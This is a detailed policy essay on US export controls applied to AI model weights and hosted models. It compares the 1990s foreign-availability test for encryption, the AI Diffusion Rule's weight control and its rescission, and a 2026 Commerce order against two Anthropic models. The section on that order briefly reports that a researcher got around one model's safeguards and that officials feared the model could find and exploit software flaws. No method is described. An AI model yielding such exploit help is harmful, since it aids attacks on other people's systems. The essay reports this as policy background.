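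The National Research Council's panel found similar problems just by reading brochures and manuals. One Danish product used DES, but the user had to type the key as eight ordinary characters. If the user chose only lower-case letters, there were 26^8 possible keys, or about 209 billion. That is equivalent to a key of less than 38 bits, weaker than the 40-bit products American companies could already export. An Israeli product had a "super-password" supplied by the vendor.

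The panel had no reason to think American security products were better on average. It cited a magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography who got into protected files from four of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

Later claims about quality were no better supported. In its report to Congress for 1999, the Bureau of Export Administration cited the 656 foreign products but still called claims of widespread availability inaccurate, partly because it considered American encryption superior. *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, a Cato Institute paper (Wolfe 1998), had already disputed that superiority. Hoffman and colleagues, who had obtained a number of foreign and American products over the years, judged them comparable on average but did not publish test results. Schneier and colleagues also found no difference, but they relied on marketing material.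 The NSA was probably best placed to judge, but it had an interest in the answer and published little of its evidence.

It was also unclear how many people used the foreign products. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, described the joint study to a Senate committee. According to *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* (Reinsch, 1996), trade staff at 31 US embassies reported on local markets, and 36 software companies answered a questionnaire that the department mailed to about 200 firms and posted online. Nearly all the general-purpose programs with encryption, such as word processors, were American, but programs sold purely for security faced real foreign competition. In about half the countries, local sources believed that US controls had cost American companies sales.

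The National Research Council panel concluded that both sides were partly right. Controls had slowed the spread of encryption, because few foreign companies built it into everyday software and many people would not bother with a separate program. But major powers made their own strong encryption, and American controls could not prevent that. The panel also noted that most Americans didn't use encryption either, although no law stopped them, so low use abroad was weak evidence that the controls worked.

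By 1999 at least one foreign company was clearly meeting demand that US exports could not. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory committee on Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than the exported Netscape and Microsoft browsers did. Within about four years Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking software.

### The same test for weights

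If BIS controlled the weights of advanced models for national security reasons, an American developer could claim foreign availability by pointing to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The first three criteria would be easy to meet. Anyone with an internet connection can download the weights, the supplier is foreign, and the weights can be copied without limit. Running a large model takes expensive chips, but so would running the American one. BIS could also get a sample for free, whereas the surveyors at Trusted Information Systems had managed to obtain fewer than 10 percent of the products on their list by 1996.

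An American open-weight model would not count as a foreign source, even though anyone abroad could obtain it. This distinction could become hard to maintain. After the anonymous developers of the encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it in 2014, Schneier and colleagues found successors in France, Germany and Tanzania. A foreign company could similarly fine-tune an American open-weight model and release the result as its own. BIS asks exporters to what extent a foreign item is based on US technology, but its regulation doesn't specify how much US technology would disqualify the item.

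The developer would still have to show that GLM-5.3 was comparable in quality to its own model.

### How far open weights trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap in time. They take an open-weight model's score and find out when a closed model first reached it.

The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap*, a secondhand summary from Tech Jack Solutions, gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

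Epoch AI earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. If the interval is right, though, the change is small enough to be measurement error.

The lag is longer for some skills. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

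An open-weight model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much weaker than the best of them, if the leading closed developers have just made a big advance. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found in June that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Both scored 51, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

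GLM-5.3 is both foreign and open-weight, so its lag is some guide to the legal question. The lag could overstate how far behind foreign supply is, because a foreign company might have a better closed model. A closed Chinese model could count as available for exports to China, since BIS treats an item as available to a country that produces it.

There is some evidence that open-weight models are now in real use, a point on which the case for foreign encryption was weak. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis thinks DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was useless for commercially valuable work. But in the newsletter's August article, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think two open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay closed developers for.

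A lag of about four months would also complicate the legal procedure, because the Secretary has four months to decide on an exporter's request. A developer that filed on the day it finished a new closed model would probably have no foreign equivalent to cite, but one might exist by the deadline.

### Why models are harder to compare than ciphers

A standard cipher is the same in a German program as in an American one, so if both programs implement it correctly, officials need only compare key lengths. BIS accepts conformity with a published standard as evidence of comparable quality. The mistakes the National Research Council panel found were in how products handled their keys, and an expert could identify each one and explain its effect.

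Models have no such standard. Two models can have the same overall score but be good at different things, as the longer lag on cyber tasks suggests. An index hides these differences because its result depends on which benchmarks it includes and how much each one counts.

Test results also depend on the tools each model has. A model searching for software flaws will usually do better if it can run the software and check its guesses. Giving both models the same tools might favor one of them. If testers instead give each model the best tools they can build, the result depends partly on how hard they tried. Someone who downloads the foreign weights can keep adding better tools for years.

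A foreign model might match an American one only by using far more computing, for example by making twenty attempts at each problem and keeping the best. The extra computing would matter a lot to a company with millions of routine tasks, but it might not matter to a government trying to break into one valuable network. BIS's definition of comparable quality doesn't mention running costs, so officials would have to decide whether those costs were relevant to the reason for the control.

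Benchmark scores also have sampling error. Suppose a model passes 70 tasks out of 100. If the tasks are a random sample of a larger set, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the model's true pass rate could easily be from 61 to 79 percent. If a second model is tested on a separate sample of the same size, a difference of up to about 13 points could be chance. Testing both models on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

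Other errors push scores in a known direction. Developers can train on public benchmarks, or on material that resembles them, which makes a model look better than it is at new tasks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap between open and closed models was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. This suggests that estimates of the gap based mostly on public benchmarks are too short. The analysis also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host open-weight models, and a host that runs a model badly will lower its score.

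Officials can repeat any test of an open-weight model on exactly the same file, which they can't do with a closed foreign model that its developer updates every few weeks.

### Matched on coding, behind on cyber

Suppose an American developer wants to export the weights of a closed model, and a foreign company has released an open-weight model that is nearly as good at ordinary programming but much worse at breaking into computer systems. Officials count two models as comparable if their scores differ by at most 5 points. The scores below are invented.

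| Measure | American closed model | Foreign open-weight model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 82 | 80 | Comparable |
| Cyber tasks | 60 | 38 | Not comparable |
| Average of the two | 71 | 59 | Not comparable |
| Index with 90 percent weight on coding | 79.8 | 75.8 | Comparable |

The two models are the same in every row. The developer would ask for a coding test or an index made up mostly of coding, and could defend either choice because most of its customers want a model for programming. An official who opposed the export would ask for the cyber test.

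A limit in months could give yet another answer. Suppose the rule treats a lag of up to six months as comparable, and the foreign model is one month behind on coding and seven months behind on cyber tasks. The model passes on coding and fails on cyber, but it passes on average lag, which is four months, even though it failed on average score.

Better tools could also change the result. If an outside group built software that raised the foreign model's cyber score from 38 to 56, the two models would be comparable on cyber tasks. The American developer would then have a reason to publicize the improvement, or even to pay for it. Officials should test the American model with the same software before accepting that the models are comparable, because its score might rise too.

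BIS's definition of comparable quality gives some guidance, because it includes any attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. If the government controls a model's weights because they could be used in a cyberattack, the foreign model has to match them on cyber tasks. Matching them on coding isn't enough, because exporting the weights exports all of the model's abilities.

This only works if officials wrote down the purpose when they imposed the control. If a rule covers every model above some amount of training computation but doesn't name the abilities that cause concern, the choice of measure stays open until someone asks for an exemption. If the rule names several abilities, such as cyberattack and help with biological weapons, officials also have to decide whether a foreign model must match all of them. Requiring a match on all of them is safer, because if the foreign model matched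 only some, exporting the American weights would still give buyers abilities they couldn't get abroad. It would also keep the American model under export control until foreign developers caught up in the field where they were furthest behind.

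## A control on model weights that gave way to open release

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, specified in advance how models would be compared. It created ECCN 4E091, an entry for the weights of advanced AI models, and exempted closed models that were less capable than the best published one. To set the cutoff, officials would rank published models on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" and estimate how much computation it would take to train a model as good as the top one. An open release by any company, in any country, could therefore exempt other companies' closed models from the control.

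### What the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

BIS showed how to count operations for a simple network. Running one training example through a network with N weights takes about 2N operations, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N, so training on D examples takes about 6ND operations. Developers commonly use the same formula to estimate the total for a large language model, with D as the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Training a model with 1 trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the limit. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^26, so the entry would cover the model.

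Fine-tuning counted toward the total, but collecting and sorting data did not. Developers also had to count some of the computation behind AI-written training data. Suppose a company used 6 × 10^25 operations to train a new model, a fifth of them on unpublished text written by one of its older closed models, which had taken 5 × 10^25 operations to train. The company would have to add the older model's 5 × 10^25 operations and those used to generate the text, bringing the total above 10^26. If the older model's weights had been public, the company would have had to add only the operations used to generate the text.

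Exporting weights covered by 4E091 to any country required a license. BIS would presume that it should refuse applications, except those for 18 listed allies and partners such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. A license exception let companies headquartered in those places or in the United States receive the weights without an individual license if they took specified security measures. It applied even to their sites in most other countries, but not to sites in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The entry also covered weights that foreign companies had trained on advanced chips subject to US rules.

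BIS placed no new restrictions on hosted access, though a US order issued in June 2026 later treated online access to a model as an export.

### Why 10^26

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based the limit partly on availability. BIS explained that companies already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world and that foreign suppliers also offered such models, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts expected models trained with 10^26 operations to make it significantly easier to do things that threaten national security. BIS was most worried about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, military uses and mass surveillance.

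BIS chose to control weights because a model is useless without them and a copy is hard to get back. A terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights might keep the model's full capabilities permanently, and could send the file to anyone.

An American developer could not have challenged entry 4E091 through the formal foreign-availability procedure, because that procedure applies only to controls imposed for national security reasons, and BIS listed regional stability and anti-terrorism as the reasons for this one. The developer could argue from availability only through the entry's own exclusions.

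### The exclusions

Note 1 to the entry excluded published weights. The EAR defines "published" as available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. The exclusion applied to models of any size or capability.

Note 2 excluded a closed model trained with fewer operations than a reference figure. This figure was the number of operations needed to match the most advanced published model using the most efficient published training methods. The published model's developer might have used more. Note 2 also provided that the figure "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so the discovery of a better training method would not bring an excluded model back under the control.

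An exporter could apply Note 2 itself, relying on guidance from BIS or on a technical opinion from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated AI models. It could also ask BIS for a classification.

Note 1 also excluded models that people built by training published weights further, if the added training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the reference figure in Note 2, whichever was higher. The 25 percent applied to that reference figure, not to the computation that went into the original model, so a company that started from a small published model had the same allowance as one that started from the largest.

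The first number is 2 × 10^25 in BIS's introduction to the rule but 2.5 × 10^25 in the entry. The Federal Register's record of the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) lists no correction. The mistake is probably in the introduction, because the entry is the legal text and 2.5 × 10^25 is exactly 25 percent of the 10^26 limit. The difference could have mattered to a company that added 2.2 × 10^25 operations to a published model trained with 8 × 10^25, if 8 × 10^25 was also the reference figure. The total would be 1.02 × 10^26, just over the limit, and 25 percent of the reference figure would be only 2 × 10^25. The model would be exempt under the entry but would need a license under the figure in the introduction.

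### Two cases

In two hypothetical cases, the most advanced published model took 4 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^26 operations to train, respectively. Its developer used the most efficient published methods in both cases, so the reference figure equals the number of operations actually used.

One company wants to export the weights of a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. A second company has used 8 × 10^25 operations to train the published model further and wants to export the result without publishing it.

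| | Published model: 4 × 10^25 | Published model: 4 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference figure | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Operations at which the entry covers a closed model | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Closed model of 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Exempt |
| 25 percent of the reference figure | 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^26 |
| Extra training allowed on published weights | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^26 |
| Total for the derived model | 1.2 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^26 |
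| Derived model | Covered | Exempt |

In the first case, Note 2 has no effect because every model below 4 × 10^25 is already below the entry's limit of 10^26. The closed model is above both numbers, so the entry covers it. The derived model is above 10^26 in total, and its extra training is more than three times the allowance, so the entry covers it too.

In the second case, the closed model is unchanged, but it is now exempt because its training used fewer operations than the reference figure. The derived model is also exempt, because its 8 × 10^25 extra operations are within the larger allowance. Its total training took four times as many operations as that of the version that needed a license in the first case.

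A model that exceeded the allowance would not always have been controlled. In the first case, a company that added 3 × 10^25 operations would exceed the allowance of 2.5 × 10^25, but its total would be only 7 × 10^25, too low for the entry to cover. The allowance affected only people who built on the largest published models.

These results also depend on the assumption about efficient training. Suppose, in the second case, somebody had already published a method that could match the 4 × 10^26 model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The reference figure would then start at 1.5 × 10^26, so the closed model of 2 × 10^26 would need a license. The extra training allowed would fall to 3.75 × 10^25, so the derived model would need a license too. If somebody published the method a year after BIS had set the figure at 4 × 10^26, both models would stay exempt.

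### The encryption precedent

The closest precedent in the encryption rules is the equivalence clause of January 2000, which gave retail status to a product that worked as well as one already classified as retail. BIS used similar reasoning for Note 2, explaining that anyone in the world could get the weights of the best open model, so people seeking a model for harmful purposes would have no incentive to divert the weights of weaker closed ones. Under both rules, how one company distributed its product could loosen the controls on another company's product.

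Officials had already examined the retail product that others could cite under the equivalence clause, but 4E091 did not require anyone in government to examine a model before its developer published it. Unlike people posting encryption source code, the developer did not have to notify BIS either. Officials could still be testing a published model when it raised the limit for every closed model.

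Note 2 did require officials, or the exporter, to judge how capable the published model was, but only to determine which closed models to exempt. If they had found the published model very dangerous, BIS would have released more closed models from the control.

A program sold to anyone with a credit card can be a mass-market item even if the buyer may not copy it. But weights sold on the same terms would not have been "published", because the buyer could not pass them on, so 4E091 would have covered them if they were above the limit. The mass-market exemption also requires a company to offer its own product to the public, while Note 2 could exempt a closed model that its developer planned to send to just one customer, because the exemption depended only on another model being public.

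Note 2 was also broader than the foreign-availability procedure. Releases by American and foreign companies would both have counted, and the note gave the President no power to delay the exemption.

### Computation in place of capability

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called computation a reasonable proxy for performance. It cited research showing that a model's performance depends largely on its number of weights, the size of its training dataset and the computation used in training. BIS also noted that developers set a computation budget before training. A developer therefore knows early whether its model will reach the limit, without testing it for dangerous abilities.

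BIS qualified this by saying that more computation goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture". But developers keep changing their architectures and training methods, and BIS accepted that better measures might become available.

The weakness matters more in an availability rule than in a simple limit. BIS described Note 2 as exempting closed models "less powerful" than the most powerful open one, but the note compared the number of operations used in training. A closed model could be much more capable than every published model and still have taken fewer operations to train.

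Suppose in the second case above, training methods become four times as efficient over the next two years. A company uses the new methods to train a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations. With the old methods, a model that good would have taken 8 × 10^26, twice as many as the published model. The company's model is better than anything the public can get, but it is exempt because 2 × 10^26 is below the reference figure. If officials had updated the figure for the new methods, they would have lowered it to 10^26, and the model would have needed a license.

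BIS had reason to expect this. It wrote that private advances in training methods already let closed developers get more capability than open developers from the same amount of computation. Even a reference figure based on the most efficient published methods would not account for those advances.

The opposite error could also occur. A company that trained badly might spend 5 × 10^26 operations on a closed model worse than the published one, and it would need a license to export weights that nobody had much reason to steal.

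The rule against lowering the figure still made sense, because without it a company could store weights abroad lawfully and then need a license for its next transfer because of a research paper published that week. BIS could have kept that protection for existing models and used an updated figure for new ones, but the note did not distinguish between them.

The protection a given key length offered also changed over time, but in a way that suited the government better. As computers got faster, government codebreakers could break the exportable products more easily. A fixed limit on training computation, by contrast, lets companies export stronger models every year, because improved training methods make a model trained with just under 10^26 operations more capable.

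The reference figure would also have been hard to calculate. Officials would have had to choose and weight the benchmarks and estimate the computation needed to build an equally capable model, which they could not check without training one. If one expert put the figure at 1.5 × 10^26 operations and another at 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need a license under the first estimate but not the second.

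### Why BIS left out published weights

BIS said it excluded published weights because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations and considered the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It had also decided that "for now" the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. Small research groups could use open weights to study safety and defenses against cyberattacks, and small companies could build products that needed expertise the leading developers lacked, such as translation software. Governments could examine the models' risks for themselves.

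BIS also said the exclusion was consistent with its general practice, since the EAR normally don't cover published technology. It cited a July 2024 Commerce Department report on open weights and said the government would keep monitoring their risks.

BIS did not list free speech among these reasons, but the exclusion let it avoid a difficult First Amendment question. Posting a file on a public website makes it available in every country, so without the exclusion, a developer would have needed a license to publish weights above the limit, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial. If weights are speech, that requirement would closely resemble the licensing system that the Ninth Circuit panel rejected in *Bernstein*.

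The argument that weights are speech starts from the source-code cases. Courts protected source code even though it makes computers do things. A researcher may publish weights so that others can study and test the work, which is why Bernstein wanted to publish his cipher. Very few people can learn much by reading weights directly, but most people can't read source code either.

However, programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, while training software produces weights automatically. Most people download weights to run the model, so the *Bernstein* dissent's argument from how people use code is stronger for weights. BIS's own categories are inconclusive. BIS classified 4E091 as technology, a control-list category that consists largely of technical information. By contrast, the government controls encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any "informational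 value", according to the software's entry on the list.

The question was still open in late 2026. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. 4E091 lacked the safeguards that the *Bernstein* panel required, such as quick review by a court, and its presumption of denial would have been especially hard to defend if BIS had applied it to publication.

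Even if weights are speech, a court might uphold a control on national security grounds, a question that *Junger* left open for source code. The government could argue that there is more reason to control a model that helps people build weapons than a cipher. The speech claim is also much weaker when a company sends weights privately to a paying customer. By excluding published weights, BIS kept its control over private transfers and avoided the cases where developers would have had the strongest argument.

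### Whether the exclusion emptied the rule

A critic could fairly say that the exclusion permitted a more dangerous transfer than the one the rule restricted. Suppose an American company wants to send the weights of a closed model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, to one bank headquartered in Brazil, which was not among the 18 favored destinations. No published model comes close to that size, so the company needs a license, which BIS will probably refuse. But it could post the same file on a public website without a license, and the bank could download it there, as could anyone in China. Publishing the weights might also raise the reference figure and free competitors' closed models from the license requirement.

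But BIS was mainly trying to stop others from obtaining weights that their owners wanted to keep. It believed that developers of the most advanced closed models guarded their weights closely. A company that has spent a fortune training a model will rarely give it away just to reach one customer. The rule would have determined where such a company could store its weights abroad and what security it needed there.

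The exemption for models equal to published ones is also easier to defend if the aim was delay. BIS wanted advanced models to spread in stages, so that people could understand the risks of each generation and develop protections before its weights spread worldwide. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by months, so a control that ended when they caught up could still have provided some delay. It is a separate question whether a few months would have justified a worldwide licensing system.

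This reply is convincing for the market that BIS described in January 2025, when the leading developers had strong reasons to keep their weights private, but less so as a defense of a lasting rule. The control would have worked only while no developer chose to publish a model near the frontier, and the rule gave BIS no power over that choice. If BIS later decided that open models had become too dangerous, it could have amended Note 1 for future releases, but the models already published would have stayed public and kept the reference figure high.

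### Rescission

Exporters never had to comply with 4E091. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before publication, but BIS gave companies until May 15 to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that BIS would replace the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. According to Mondaq, the administration objected that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed diplomatic relations. Some prominent AI and technology companies had criticized the rule as a burden on American business, while others had supported it.

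The announcement did not repeal the entry, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. BIS had not sent Congress the press release. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on May 12, found that the decision not to enforce was a rule under the Act, but that the planned rescission was not yet final enough to review.

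BIS had already tried once to replace the rule. It sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House budget office on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Under the government's published plan, that final rule would have rescinded only portions of the AI Diffusion Rule.

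The Bureau of Industry and Security finally rescinded the control on model weights in a rule restricting foreign companies' use of advanced chips in data centers abroad. Its November 15 announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), did not mention model weights. The rule took effect when it was published on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists what the rule removed, including entry 4E091, the provision that extended the entry to foreign-trained weights, and the license exception for trusted companies. Removing the entry also removed its exclusions for published models and their equals.

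## Whether access over the internet counts as availability

Five months before BIS removed the entry for model weights, the Commerce Department used export controls against two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic, their American developer, was running both as hosted services, and no customer had received the weights. Commerce treated a foreigner's use of the models as an export.

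It is unclear whether the law allowed regulators to require licenses for foreign users of hosted models. Anyone who classifies weights by availability also has to decide whether a model that millions of people use online is "available" enough to free its weights from control. Settling the legal question wouldn't settle this one, because Congress could require a license for every foreign user while the developer still held the only copy of the weights.

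### BIS's opinions on cloud services

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answers companies' questions about the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) in letters called advisory opinions. In a January 2009 opinion, it told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology (BIS, 2009). The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality.

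Under the opinion, a provider that sent the customer controlled software, or unpublished instructions for using the service, would still be exporting those items. A separate rule requires Americans to get a license for any service they know will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missiles in certain countries.

BIS's 2011 opinion dealt with foreign IT administrators at a cloud company who might see customers' controlled files while maintaining its systems. BIS did not treat the company as exporting the files to the administrators, but it left the customer's responsibility unclear. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) discussed this gap.

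The 2014 opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts*, is the closest to hosted AI. A company asked about an online store whose customers would use programs on an American server without downloading them, and BIS concluded that nobody had exported any software. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a foreigner running Photoshop this way, with much the same result as if the program were on his own computer.

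BIS applied this even to the more restricted encryption products under 5D002. A foreign government agency that needed a license to download such a program could do the same work without one by using the program on an American server, though it would not get a copy.

BIS added that there "may be export of technology in this context" but did not explain. This caveat matters more for AI than it did for Photoshop, which returns an edited version of the customer's own photograph, because a model can return information the customer never had, such as instructions for making a controlled item. None of the three opinions considered such a service, and BIS had warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations.

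### What counts as a release

A company can export technology without sending it abroad. If an American chip company shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer in its California office, this counts as a *deemed export* to India under the EAR. Revealing technology or source code to a foreign person is called a *release*.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains how BIS narrowed this idea in 2016. For a release to occur, the foreign person has to learn something about the technology itself, so a brief look at an item or a theoretical chance to access the technology is not necessarily a release.

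The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the compiled form of a program. The chip company could let the engineer use a controlled program in California, but it might need a license to show him the source code, because he could learn from it how the program works. Sending the object code to him in India would still be an export, since a copy would leave the country.

Weights are as hard to read as object code, but BIS treated them as technology in 4E091, and the Harvard essay accepts that giving a foreign employee direct access to them is probably a release. A customer of a hosted model sees neither the weights nor the source code.

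### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 was Anthropic's most powerful model on general sale. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organizations, because Anthropic considered its hacking abilities too dangerous for wide release.

On Friday, June 12, 2026, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed a license before any foreign person could use either model. This included foreigners inside the United States and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own foreign employees. (Under the EAR, permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.)

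Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a license. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon had told officials that one of its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared that users could get the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and noted that the same method worked on models that had been on the market for months.

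Anthropic could not tell on short notice which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued on June 23. It had been using Fable 5 to build its product, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute.

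On June 26, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He did not mention Fable 5. So for a few days, some organizations could use Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general sale, while Fable 5, which it had sold to the public, stayed offline.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, writing that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by them. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Fable 5 became available to the public again, but Mythos 5 only to vetted American organizations. Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) reports that Legion had voluntarily dropped its suit by July 7.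 No court had decided whether Commerce's order was lawful.

The government did not give up the claim. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter had not needed review by other departments. He also warned developers that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process for showing the government new models before release, S&P Global (2026) reported.

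### Commerce's case, and the objections

Commerce never had to defend its reading of "export" in court, so its reasoning has to be inferred from the letter and from what lawyers expected it to argue. Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the EAR, lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

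Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that foreign intelligence services might well want these models. But the second provision concerns particular countries, while the order covered Legion's Canadian developers as well as intelligence officers in Beijing. Both grounds also presuppose an export, release or transfer.

The simplest theory is that the model is controlled technology and that using the model releases it. This conflicts with the three cloud opinions, which BIS still had on its website. It also stretches the word "release", since a customer can use a model for a year without learning what is in its weights. Mayer Brown adds that "technology" in the statute means information necessary to develop, produce or use some item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify one. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act, a bill then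 before Congress, wanted to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests they doubted BIS already had it.

Commerce might instead argue that access amounts to a release because customers can use a model's answers to train a copy, a method called distillation. The Harvard essay responds that BIS does not treat object code as a release of the source code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work. This comparison holds for users inside the United States but helps less with users abroad, because sending them object code is an export anyway. For users abroad, the 2014 opinion is the better objection.

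The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised a third theory, that some individual answers are controlled technology. If a model gives a foreign customer unpublished information required to make a controlled item, the customer has plainly received controlled technology. This is the most convincing theory, and it fits BIS's reservation in 2014. But it would justify controlling only certain answers, and Lutnick restricted the models themselves. His order also stopped customers from using Fable 5 for tasks such as correcting an email, which would give them no controlled technology.

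The objections are stronger under the law as BIS had explained it until then. BIS could change its published interpretation, though a court might then decide that the statute does not allow the new one. Economic sanctions, the government's other main tool, already cover some cloud services. But the sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

### Renting chips abroad

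Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent time on the same chips in countries such as Malaysia. In November 2026, BIS restricted this remote access in a more conventional way, by adding section 744.24 to the EAR in the same rule that rescinded 4E091.

Suppliers now need a license to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if they know that a data center will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that scores about 15,800. Data centers that pool their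 computing count as one, and the requirement also applies if a data center starts renting to such companies after the chips arrive, according to Morrison Foerster.

The June order and the November rule both concern online activity, but BIS had a firmer basis for the rule. A chip in Malaysia has physically left the United States or come under US jurisdiction in some other way, so BIS already controlled it, and the rule sets a condition on how its owner uses it. The rule also names the countries, sets a threshold and was open to public comment, whereas Commerce sent the June order privately to one company and applied it to foreigners everywhere.

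Even so, parts of the rule are doubtful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the rule a significant exception to the 2009 opinion, to the extent that it licenses the service of providing computing. It also notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act. BIS maintains that its rules have barred such rentals since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief.

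The rule mostly concerns customers who rent chips to run their own programs. But it also requires a license when the computing is used to train or supply models for the restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A large hosted AI service for Chinese businesses, running on American chips in a third country, could therefore need a license. The rule would not affect a person in Paris using a chatbot.

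BIS treated the ready supply of rented computing as a gap to close rather than a reason to relax the control on chips. It could still close the gap because the owners of the chips could stop renting them out.

### Many users, one copy

Suppose a developer's AI model has ten million paying subscribers around the world, and the developer wants to send the model's weights to a company abroad. A control like 4E091 covers the weights, so the developer asks for an exemption, arguing that the model is already available to everyone.

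A hosted model's weights are not "published". The definition includes subscriptions that anyone may buy, but only subscriptions to the published material itself, such as the articles in a technical journal. Subscribers to a hosted model get answers, and however many they collect, they do not get the file of weights that the developer wants to export.

The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic had a "plausible out" in June because the EAR exempt widely disseminated software. That argument seems weak, because Anthropic had not distributed its models to anyone. It would be stronger if Commerce insisted that using a model amounts to receiving it. Anthropic could then reply that it had given Fable 5 to the general public before the order, although its terms of use would still count as a restriction on passing the model on.

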